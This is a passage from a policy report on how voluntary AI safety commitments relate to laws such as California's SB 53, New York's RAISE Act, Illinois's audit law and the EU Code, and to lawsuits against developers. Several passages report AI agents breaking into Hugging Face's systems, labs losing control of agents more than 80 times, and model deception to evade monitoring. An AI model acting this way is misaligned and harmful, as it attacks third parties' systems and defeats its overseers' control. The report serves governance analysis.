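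OpenAI did report the intrusion, and Australian officials might otherwise never have known what caused it. Compulsory reporting might not have been faster. Under the quarterly schedule that BIS proposed in 2024, the first reporting date after August would have been 15 October. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, although the Medicare intrusion might not meet its definition of one. If it did, and if OpenAI knew before 26 August, a report on 10 September would have been late.

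Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI goes further in *LawAI Partners With CSIS Wadhwani AI Center*, concluding from the agent failures of 2026 that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient." Arnold calls for compulsory incident reporting, the ability to investigate serious incidents, and more visibility into how companies use models internally. The Medicare case supports investigation and internal visibility at least as well as compulsory reporting, since most of the delay may have come before OpenAI knew there was anything to report.

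### What voluntary and compulsory requests produced

| Request | Could the company refuse? | What the public can read | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK request, 2023 | Yes | Seven companies' answers | Probably helped lead to the Seoul promise on frameworks |
| Survey under Executive Order 14110, 2024 | No | A short official description | A proposed rule, never finalised; later bills use the same threshold |
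| FTC demand to OpenAI, 2023 | No | The leaked questions | No known case |
| FTC study of AI investments, 2024 | No | A staff report | No rule or case announced with it |
| FTC study of companion chatbots, 2025 | No | The questions and the companies' names | Character.AI restricted under-18s, partly for other reasons |
| Senators' letter to OpenAI, 2024 | Yes | The letter and Altman's response | A repeated promise |
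| California and Delaware letter, 2025 | Yes, but at some risk | The letter and the later conditions | Conditions on OpenAI's restructuring |
| European Commission requests, 2026 | No | Very little so far | Too early to tell |

The voluntary requests allowed more outside scrutiny. Companies knew the public would read their answers to the British government, so they left out anything sensitive or embarrassing. Still, researchers could compare the answers within days and show which policies were missing. Nobody outside the US government can do the same with the 2024 survey, whose answers were probably more detailed.

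Requiring companies to answer worked better than relying on voluntary disclosure for subjects they don't want to publish, such as unreleased models, the location of computing clusters, and the security of model weights. It is unknown how officials used this information. They may have used it to prepare for new models or to warn a company about its security, but the confidentiality rules would keep that hidden. They may also have left most of the answers unread and learned very little.

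Legal force doesn't explain which requests led companies to change their conduct. The conditions on OpenAI came from officials whose consent it needed, and Character.AI acted while facing lawsuits. The 2024 survey was backed by federal law, but no company is known to have changed its conduct because of it.

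## Why might a voluntary arrangement lead to stronger or weaker rules?

A voluntary commitment can make a later law easier to write, make that law seem unnecessary, or give the companies that committed a reason to want it. People made versions of all three arguments about frontier AI within months of the first White House commitments, and economists had worked out most of them for pollution two decades earlier.

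### How a promise could become a law

Suppose the imaginary company Larkfield promises its government that it will test each new model for help with biological weapons. The argument from precedent is that this can turn into a law in four steps:

1. Larkfield writes a report on each test, so outsiders have something to read.
2. Officials who read the reports pick up the company's terms, and both sides hire people who know how to run or check the tests.
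3. After a few years, everyone can see that the tests take two weeks and don't stop Larkfield from releasing models. Opponents of a law can no longer say that such tests are impossible.
4. A legislator copies the description of the tests into a bill and adds a fine for skipping them.

In 2023 Ee and O'Brien wrote that it remained to be seen whether the White House commitments would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". Part of the answer came that October, when Executive Order 14110 turned the July promise to share information into a legal duty, as Fortune (2023) reported. The promises may have helped with the wording, but three months was too short for anyone to learn whether the practice worked.

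Wildeford gave a fuller version of the argument in February 2025. A company first writes its own policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and governments then get several companies to agree on broad goals, as they did in Seoul. The companies work out how to meet the goals, and whatever works becomes standard practice. If too few companies adopt it or it proves insufficient, legislators can make it binding and add requirements. He thinks this trial period is crucial because rules written in advance can backfire. He cites American environmental reviews, which sometimes take more than four or five years and have delayed clean energy projects.

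On this account, legislators act when voluntary practice falls short. If every company kept a promise and it worked, legislators would have little reason to pass a law. The case for a law is probably strongest when some companies follow a practice and others ignore it, because the practice has been shown to be possible but somebody needs to enforce it.

Wildeford also describes a route to stronger rules that doesn't need a legislature. When a court decides whether a company was negligent, it often looks at what similar companies do. If most AI developers test whether their models can help someone make biological weapons, a developer that doesn't could lose a lawsuit over the resulting harm, even if it never promised to test. This might make companies wary of letting a costly practice become common, since failing to follow it could later count against them.

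Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in September 2026, agrees that voluntary schemes can be a first stage, but warns that the move to binding law "doesn't happen naturally". She says these schemes build regulators' technical skills and get companies to help write rules they might otherwise fight. Someone then has to enforce the rules, and she favours using tools the executive branch already controls, such as budgets and purchasing. She compares a voluntary scheme that became binding with one that lapsed, and the main difference was whether the government had this kind of leverage over the organisations involved.

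Liu also points out that immediately after Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary federal review of frontier models, people called on Congress to make it compulsory. The calls show demand for a law, but many of those people may have wanted compulsory review before the order existed.

### Opponents who accept the argument

Some opponents of regulation also think that small requirements grow into large ones, so they resist even a duty to report. On the day President Biden signed the 2023 order, Adam Thierer argued in the R Street Institute's *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage* that agencies could gradually convert voluntary guidance into "a sort of back-door regulatory regime". This guidance included NIST's framework for managing AI risks, which he did not object to as long as it stayed voluntary. He also warned that agencies could regulate AI indirectly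 through government purchasing, the method Liu recommended three years later.

Thierer told a House subcommittee in 2024 that the order's provisions on discrimination and the FTC "open the door to a new regulatory regime" that Congress had never authorised. Twenty state attorneys general had already written to the Commerce Department to object to the order.

In Hardcore Software's *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* (2023), former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky argued that harmless-sounding phrases in the order, such as "safe and secure", become "springboards for further regulations" once agencies start using them. He also noted that the order took its definition of AI from a 2020 law meant to fund AI research, and complained that the definition was broad enough to cover a spreadsheet that gives advice on shares. The drafters reused the definition because it was already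 in the statute book, which shows how terms from a law meant to encourage a technology can spread into its regulation.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected many such objections in *Reactions to the Executive Order* (2023). A reader replied with a comparison to restaurants, for which a new fire safety standard is fairly easy to pass because the law already defines them and officials already track them. The 2023 order did little with terms like "model weights", but the reader thought that putting them into a government document would make later rules easier to write.

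Mowshowitz favours strict rules for the most powerful models, but he agreed with the opponents about where the order might lead. The investor Paul Graham worried that the order was a move to regulate computing power, and Mowshowitz replied that laying the groundwork for such regulation was partly the point. He also accepted that a reporting duty with a fixed threshold would cover more and more models as computing power became cheaper, without anyone voting to extend it. But he thought the reports would be a small burden, and that by the critics' reasoning a government should never be allowed to ask what was going on.

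The order's later history partly supports both sides. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reporting, which was the kind of growth that opponents expected, but it never finalised the proposal. The threshold of 10^26 operations did reappear in later bills.

Not all opponents object to voluntary schemes. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had criticised the 2023 order, called voluntary model-sharing under the 2026 order helpful and reasonable in *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* (2026), but warned of the temptation to go further. But Clark (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Order Tests Big Tech's Appetite for Oversight* that some AI leaders feared voluntary review would become stricter. The Center for American Progress argued that the review was already voluntary in name only.

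### How a promise could weaken the law

The opposite argument is that voluntary commitments lead to weaker rules because they make people less worried, let companies write the standard, and then keep that standard low.

Liu counts companies' involvement in drafting rules as an advantage, because they understand the technology and are less likely to fight rules they helped to write. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, worries about this involvement because companies know which tests they would pass. In July 2023 she said that the companies wanted to help "develop the test by which they will be graded", as quoted in Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments*. Both could be right, since a rule that companies helped to write might be practical but too easy to meet.

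The linguist Emily Bender told Tech Brew that the commitments might be vague because the companies would not accept anything more specific. A legislature can pass a rule that companies dislike, but officials negotiating a voluntary commitment can only get terms the companies will agree to.

Although Sinofsky opposes regulation, he made a similar complaint about the 2023 order. He guessed that large AI companies had suggested the computing thresholds because they knew the numbers wouldn't interfere with their plans, but he admitted he had no idea where the numbers came from.

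A weak promise can lower the standard even if legislators do act. Suppose Larkfield promises to publish its test results but reserves the right to withhold anything it considers dangerous. A legislator who copies the promise may copy that exception too. Without the promise, they might have let a regulator decide what to withhold. Or they might have found the subject too difficult and written nothing, in which case the weak promise led to a stronger law. We can't tell from the law's text which would have happened.

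### When does a promise pay for itself?

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) contains the best-known model of how voluntary commitments can prevent laws. It is about pollution, but the same reasoning can apply to an AI company.

Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. A proposed law would cost Larkfield 100 and has a 50% chance of passing, so its expected cost is 50. Larkfield can instead make a promise that costs 20 to keep:

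| What Larkfield does | Cost of the promise | Chance of the law | Expected cost of the law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no promise | 0 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Makes a promise that reassures people | 20 | 10% | 10 | 30 |
| Makes a promise that hardly reassures anyone | 20 | 40% | 40 | 60 |

Larkfield should make the promise if it cuts the chance of the law to 10%, but not if the chance only falls to 40%. The break-even point is 30%, where the total is 50 with or without the promise.

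If the promise costs only 2, Larkfield gains even if the chance of the law falls only from 50% to 47%, because its expected total cost is then 49 rather than 50. So a cheap promise doesn't show that the company expected it to stop a law. The promise may also prepare the company for the law. If the 20 that Larkfield spends pays for work the law would require anyway, the law would later cost only 80, and the promise is worth making whenever it lowers the chance of the law below 37.5%.

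A promise can reduce the chance of a law by making it less worthwhile to campaign for one. Maxwell and colleagues assume that citizens have to spend time and money to get a law passed. Suppose a law would be worth 50 to a group of campaigners, and a campaign that is sure to succeed would cost them 30. Without a promise, they would campaign and gain 20. If Larkfield's promise already gives them benefits worth 25, the law would add only another 25, which is less than the cost of the campaign. They therefore don't campaign, and they end up with 25 instead of 20. Under some conditions, then, a promise that prevents a law can be good for everyone.

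This conclusion depends on the company keeping its promise. If Larkfield drops the promise after the campaigners have stopped, the campaigners lose the 25 and have to start again. In the Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), Thomas Lyon, one of the three economists, argues that this is unlikely to harm the public, because campaigners can use the resources they saved and may even build on what the industry has done. That is plausible if the cost of a campaign stays the same. But if public attention has moved on and a campaign would now cost 60, the campaigners have lost both the promise and the law.

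Maxwell and colleagues also found that companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation rose. They measured that threat by membership of conservation groups. The finding supports the idea that companies act when they fear a law, but it isn't direct evidence that their action prevents the law.

The model also helps explain why companies often make promises together. Suppose there are six companies like Larkfield, and the chance of a law falls from 50% to 10% if all six promise. If each promise contributes equally, a company that promises alone cuts the chance only to about 43%, and its total cost rises from 50 to about 63. Once the other five have promised, the sixth company's total cost is about 17 if it stays out and 30 if it joins. Each company would therefore prefer to stay out while the others promise. A joint signing ceremony makes it harder to stay out unnoticed,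 although Microsoft still stayed out of the Accord.

The threat of a law probably doesn't explain the July 2023 commitments. Congress was divided, and in October 2023 Thierer thought a comprehensive AI law was unlikely in the near term. If Larkfield saw only a 10% chance of a law that would cost it 100, the expected cost would be 10, so avoiding the law would not justify a promise that cost 20. It is more likely that the commitments cost the companies little, since several covered things they already did, or that the companies had other motives, such as good publicity.

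This fits better with the explanation in Lyon (2000), *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, that a government may offer a voluntary scheme because opposition has blocked anything stronger. In that case, the scheme hasn't displaced a law, because no law could have passed. But Lyon warned in 2003 that such schemes can still do damage later. If companies expect that defeating a bill will get them a comfortable voluntary programme with some government help, they have more reason to spend money on defeating it.

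### Why might a company want the law?

After a company has paid for safeguards, it may want a law that makes its rivals pay too. Suppose a developer called Larkfield has already spent 20 on safeguards, and a bill would require every developer to adopt the same ones. The bill would cost Larkfield another 5 in paperwork, but a rival starting from nothing would pay 25. If the rival then has to raise its prices or delay its models, and Larkfield gains 10 in extra business, Larkfield is 5 better off with the law.

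Larkfield would still oppose the stricter law that costs it 100. It wants a law that requires no more than it already does, so its support for regulation could help both to pass a bill and to keep it weak.

Innes and Sam (2008) review why companies reduce pollution voluntarily and list both motives, discouraging campaigns for tighter standards and encouraging standards that raise rivals' costs. Lyon thinks the motive often depends on who acts. A whole industry acting together usually wants to avoid a law, while a single company acting ahead of the others may want one, as DuPont apparently did with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Going first also shows legislators that the standard is affordable, which may convince them more than lobbying would.

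A large AI company can afford safeguards that would ruin a small one, so its example may lead legislators to underestimate the cost to smaller companies. The AI researcher Yann LeCun warned that big companies were trying to shape regulation to keep the field for themselves, according to the Federalist Society's *Biden's EO on AI Regulation Could Birth Monopolists*.

A company may also want its rivals bound for a more public-spirited reason. Wildeford describes the competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone is better off if all companies are careful, but each can gain by cutting corners while the others don't. A company that wants to be careful therefore needs a law to stop its rivals from gaining this advantage. Outsiders can't tell this company from one that wants to burden its rivals, because both would ask for the same bill.

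### What each argument predicts

| | Promises prepare the way for law | Promises displace law | Companies that have paid want rivals bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The law reuses terms from the promises and adds duties, outside checks or penalties | No law passes, or the law copies the promises with their exceptions and blocks stricter rules | The law requires what the leading companies already do, and covers companies that promised nothing |
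| Timing | Laws follow after a practice has run for some time, and come sooner where promises exist | Companies offer promises when a bill looks likely to pass, and the bill then stalls | Companies ask for a law after they have paid for their own safeguards |
| Lobbying | Companies find it hard to call a duty unworkable if they already perform it, and opponents fight even reporting rules | Companies cite their promises as a reason not to legislate | Companies split, and those with expensive safeguards support the bill |

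A promise's wording appearing in a statute is weak evidence for any one of the three arguments, because all three allow for it. The legislators' additions and omissions are more informative. A law that requires a report companies had promised, and lets a regulator check it, fits the precedent argument well. A law that repeats the promise and bars states from requiring more looks like displacement, unless stricter state laws had no chance of passing.

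Timing alone doesn't show whether a promise stopped a bill. A bill that fails a month after companies make a promise might have failed anyway. It would help to know whether legislators who had supported the bill changed their minds and gave the promise as their reason. Comparing similar places with and without promises would also help, but most large AI companies make the same promises everywhere.

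Lobbying is the easiest to observe, though companies often act through trade groups. When the 2023 order appeared, NetChoice, whose members included Amazon, Google and Meta, called it "red tape", according to The Washington Times (2023). All three had signed the White House commitments that July. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the order's emphasis on testing models. This split fits the argument about rivals, although Clark did not ask for a law to burden competitors.

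### Where the arguments can fail

The argument from precedent holds only if legislators can read the documents, and neither the Accord nor the confidential survey of 2024 gives outsiders much to copy. Although a definition can remain in an old executive order for years, officials also need to keep the staff who understand the material, and a team of model testers can leave in a month.

An abandoned promise can also be used as evidence against a law. An opponent of a compulsory pause can point out that even Anthropic gave up its general pledge to pause. A supporter can reply that Anthropic did so because its rivals weren't bound, which is a reason to pass a law that binds them.

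Wildeford also notes that aviation had decades to turn voluntary practices into rules, while AI systems can go from guessing at a task to outperforming people in two or three years. By the time a practice has proved itself, the models it suits may no longer be in use. He adds that safety rules often follow a disaster, and that a large enough AI disaster might leave nobody alive to write them.

A voluntary promise can take the place of law only while people believe the company will keep it. After a public breach, legislators can quote the promise to show that the company knew what it should have done.

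To prevent a law, a voluntary commitment also has to satisfy the people who could pass it. A pledge to the White House may please a president who doesn't want new rules, but legislators in California and the European Union can still write their own. Companies that want to prevent those laws need a commitment that reassures these legislators too, or a federal law that overrides state laws, though a federal law wouldn't bind the European Union.

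## How have company promises gained legal force?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which companies had done by choice. The European Union lets companies sign a voluntary code to show that they comply with its AI Act. Prosecutors have also used older laws against OpenAI, including those on deceptive business practices.

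### The three state laws

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute specifically about frontier AI and reports that Governor Gavin Newsom called it a blueprint for other states. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), and Illinois with Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) in July 2026.

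| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must comply** | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Large frontier developers, defined in much the same way | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| **What they must publish** | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | The same, plus a summary of each audit and a redacted audit report |
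| **Must they follow their own framework?** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Deadline for reporting a serious incident** | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Outside audit** | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| **Highest penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same as New York |
| **In force from** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

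The laws are alike because legislators copied from each other. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, Illinois borrowed many of its core obligations from the other two states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes Illinois passages that repeat whole phrases from California's law, such as the one encouraging disclosures "consistent with, or superior to, industry best practices".

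The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer just above the $500 million threshold earns $1 million in less than a day. Members of the public can't sue under either the California or the Illinois law, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Enforcement therefore depends on whether each state's attorney general decides to act.

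### Did California copy the promises?

Several parts of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, closely resemble the White House commitments of 2023 or the Seoul commitments of 2024.

| Subject | Voluntary text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Seoul: "thresholds at which severe risks" would be intolerable | "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk |
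| Theft of models | White House: "proprietary and unreleased model weights" | "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" |
| How people should use a model | White House: "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" | "intended uses" and "restrictions or conditions on uses" |
| Outside testers | Seoul: "how, if at all, external actors" take part | "extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" |
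| Management | Seoul: "internal accountability and governance frameworks" | "internal governance practices" |

Similar wording doesn't prove borrowing. Anyone writing about model theft would probably mention unreleased weights, because nobody needs to steal weights that are already public.

The findings at the start of SB 53 are better evidence. The Legislature wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks" as a best practice. It also found that some developers' reporting was too inconsistent or incomplete to protect the public, and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory. This fits the argument that a voluntary practice leads to law when some companies follow it and others don't. The law also lets a developer put the required information in "a system card or model card", so companies could keep using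 a format they had invented.

It is unclear whether California needed the promises to pass a law. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had introduced an earlier bill on frontier models in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In its findings, the Legislature also credited the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which experts wrote at Newsom's request. The report recommended transparency, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so some of SB 53's duties may have come from it.

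The companies didn't control the drafting either. An analysis by the California Legislature lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Anthropic supported the bill before it passed and said the bill would formalise what it and many of its competitors already did. OpenAI and some other companies raised concerns, which Wiener took as a sign that the bill was "actually doing something", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

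### What the law added and left out

California's SB 53 fixes some of the problems with the companies' promises. It now requires a developer to publish its report by the time it makes a new frontier model available to others, which would rule out a delay like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The law has no general exception for experimental releases, but it exempts access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model.

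SB 53 also limits how much companies can keep secret. The White House commitments let a company withhold dangerous findings without telling anyone it had done so. Legislators kept this exception but made it harder to abuse. A developer can still remove information to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

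Some duties go beyond what companies promised in 2023 and 2024. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They may not retaliate against employees who report such risks. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

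But SB 53 leaves out the most demanding Seoul promise, which was to hold back a model if the company can't keep the model's risks below the threshold. In SB 53, a threshold only marks when a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the company decides what to do next. The company must describe how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model, but the law doesn't require that the review be able to stop the release.

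The White House promises on bias, bug bounties and research into social harms also have no equivalent in SB 53. California dealt with AI-generated media in a separate 2024 law, Senate Bill 942, which requires large providers to offer a free tool for checking whether their system made an image, video or sound recording. The law closely matches the White House promise on AI-generated media, which also doesn't cover text, though similar proposals were common by then.

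### When a company must follow its own framework

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Suppose such a developer writes that it will never release a model that helps an untrained person make a nerve agent. Breaking that promise in 2024 would have drawn criticism, but now California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

A competitor that promised only to "consider appropriate measures" for such a model could release it with almost no legal risk from that promise, because it could easily claim to have considered some measures. SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to make their frameworks vaguer, although the frameworks must still cover ten subjects.

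Larkfield could also change its framework. The law gives it 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. It could drop the rule about nerve agents on 1 March, release the model on 2 March, and publish the change and its justification at the end of the month. The attorney general might argue that the previously published version still applied on 2 March, but no court has ruled on this.

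SB 53 doesn't prohibit a company from weakening its framework, and Anthropic withdrew its general pledge to pause in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect. Anthropic had also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California in December 2025, and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A company that separates its commitments this way may be legally required to follow only the compliance document, while its best-known promises remain voluntary. It still can't mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risks, whichever document it uses.

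The first prominent allegation of a breach came from the Midas Project, the group that had graded companies on the Seoul commitments. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it rated High for hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project claimed that the framework required safeguards against misalignment at that level, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If both claims are true, OpenAI violated its own framework and therefore SB 53.

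According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model could both hack well and work independently for long periods. OpenAI also said that its tests had not shown that GPT-5.3-Codex could work independently for that long, and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

Neither a court nor the attorney general has publicly settled the dispute. It is unknown how a court would read an unclear safety framework. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the company that drafted it, but a framework isn't a contract. If OpenAI's defence succeeded, other companies would have more reason to write ambiguous rules. Still, the law made OpenAI explain what it thought its framework required, because violating the framework could now be illegal.

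### Incidents that the law may miss

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A developer must report a loss of control if it causes death or injury. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

Nobody is known to have died or been injured when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The incident might still qualify under another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. But the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and deception during an evaluation designed to produce it doesn't count. The evaluation in this case was testing the models' hacking ability, so OpenAI and the state could reasonably disagree about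 whether this exception applied.

Incident reports are confidential, so the public may not know whether OpenAI filed one. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary that doesn't name the companies.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had opposed. It wanted developers to be required to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for attempts to bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI was paying for much more monitoring of its own models at the time, which fits the argument that a company with expensive safeguards wants its rivals to have them too. The state was also investigating OpenAI, which gave it another reason to support a stricter law.

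Newsom had by then signed two bills meant to strengthen safeguards and an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

### The Illinois audits

Of the three states' frontier laws, only Illinois's requires an annual outside audit. Wiener's vetoed bill had a section on audits, which he left out of SB 53. In February 2026 he said California might bring audits back under its next governor, but Illinois acted within five months.

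A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Wilson Sonsini explains that the auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published with redactions. The auditor then judges whether the company has substantially complied with the law's requirements on safety frameworks.

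Auditors must have expertise in frontier AI safety and no financial conflicts, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. They must assess the company's internal controls. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report and send both to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

Under the Accord of September 2026, by contrast, an auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and the public may see nothing. The Illinois law requiring audits also came almost three months before the Accord, so the companies' joint promise can't have served as a precedent for it. The law might instead have influenced the promise. Companies that expect to need an auditor in 2028 lose little by promising to hire one in 2026, and they get time to practise.

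An Illinois audit mostly checks whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass, as it could under the Accord.

### The European code

The EU passed its law first and then used a voluntary code to fill in the details. Its member states gave the AI Act final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the companies announced the Seoul commitments, so the Act can't have been based on them.

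Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models, must also test those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, one-tenth of California's threshold.

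The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't sign must show compliance in some other way.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not the ones on transparency and copyright. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Mistral never published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. Having signed the Code, it must give the European Commission a framework if it develops a model with systemic risk, though it may not have to publish the full text.

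The chapter on safety and security resembles the frameworks that companies had already written. A signatory divides each systemic risk into levels, usually according to what a model can do, and decides in advance which levels are acceptable. It reports on each model to the Commission's AI Office, much as it would in a system card. It may go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Companies made a similar promise in Seoul, also based on their own judgement of the risks, but California left it out.

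The Act required the Code to take account of "international approaches", so the drafters had good reason to study the companies' practices, but they also added to them. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework's tracked risks in April 2025, and three months later the Code listed harmful manipulation among four risks that signatories must assess. The Code also generally expects independent outside evaluation, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

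The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €10 billion could therefore owe €300 million, while the maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation.

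A signatory's commitments under the Code can also affect the size of a fine. The Commission is not known to have fined anyone under these rules yet, although it has sent its first binding requests for information. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

### Suing a company for deception

Older laws can also make a company legally accountable for a promise. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. The FTC must show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It doesn't have to show that the company intended to deceive anyone.

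Materiality may be the hardest part to prove for a frontier safety promise. Suppose a company claims to test whether each of its models could help someone make biological weapons, but skips the test for one model. Someone who pays for that model to improve their emails might have bought it even if they had known. The FTC would have a better case if the company had falsely told hospitals that its agents never left a secure test environment, because hospitals care whether someone might break into their systems.

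The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception under section 5 of the FTC Act. Instead, it gets an order against the company and can seek penalties if the company violates it. The agency has investigated OpenAI since 2023 and has confirmed a wider industry probe, but it isn't known to have sued a frontier developer for violating a safety framework.

California went further under its own law on 16 November 2026, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. The state says these assurances were misleading because OpenAI had failed to follow its own internal policies. Lawyers had warned in 2023 of a case much like this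 one.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had found (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). It said it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and shared information with the attorney general. California disputes the last claim and accuses the company of obstructing its investigation. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

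The complaint's front page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The older laws may suit the case better because they let the state challenge statements OpenAI made before 2026 and ask a court to change how the company tests its models. They also don't require an incident to meet SB 53's definition. But the unfair competition law covers unlawful practices as well as deceptive ones, so the state might be able to use it to raise a breach of SB 53.

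California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. At that rate, 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53, but a court might count a separate violation for every customer a statement misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

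Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, have used the same unfair competition law in a complaint dated 12 November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings about catastrophe. The nonprofits argue that the companies know they can't reliably control their systems and have no realistic plan to prevent harm. Unlike the attorney general, private groups generally have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice.

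### Negligence and industry custom

A company is negligent if it harms someone by failing to take the reasonable care it owed them. Wildeford noted that a safety practice most developers follow can become evidence of what counts as reasonable care.

A company can follow industry custom and still lose in court. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, a tugboat company was held liable for barges that sank in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI company therefore couldn't rely on its competitors' weak frameworks as a complete defence.

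People have already sued frontier developers for negligence, but mostly over chatbots. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 and alleged that it had rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, in what the Florida Attorney General's Office called the first lawsuit by a state against the company (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The suit includes claims of negligence, deceptive practices and misrepresentation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). By November at least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users.

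These cases could establish how much care an AI developer owes the public. But no court is known to have found a frontier developer negligent because it lacked a safeguard that its competitors had promised. Negligence also requires harm, so a company that skips a test isn't liable for negligence if no harm results.

### What companies tell investors

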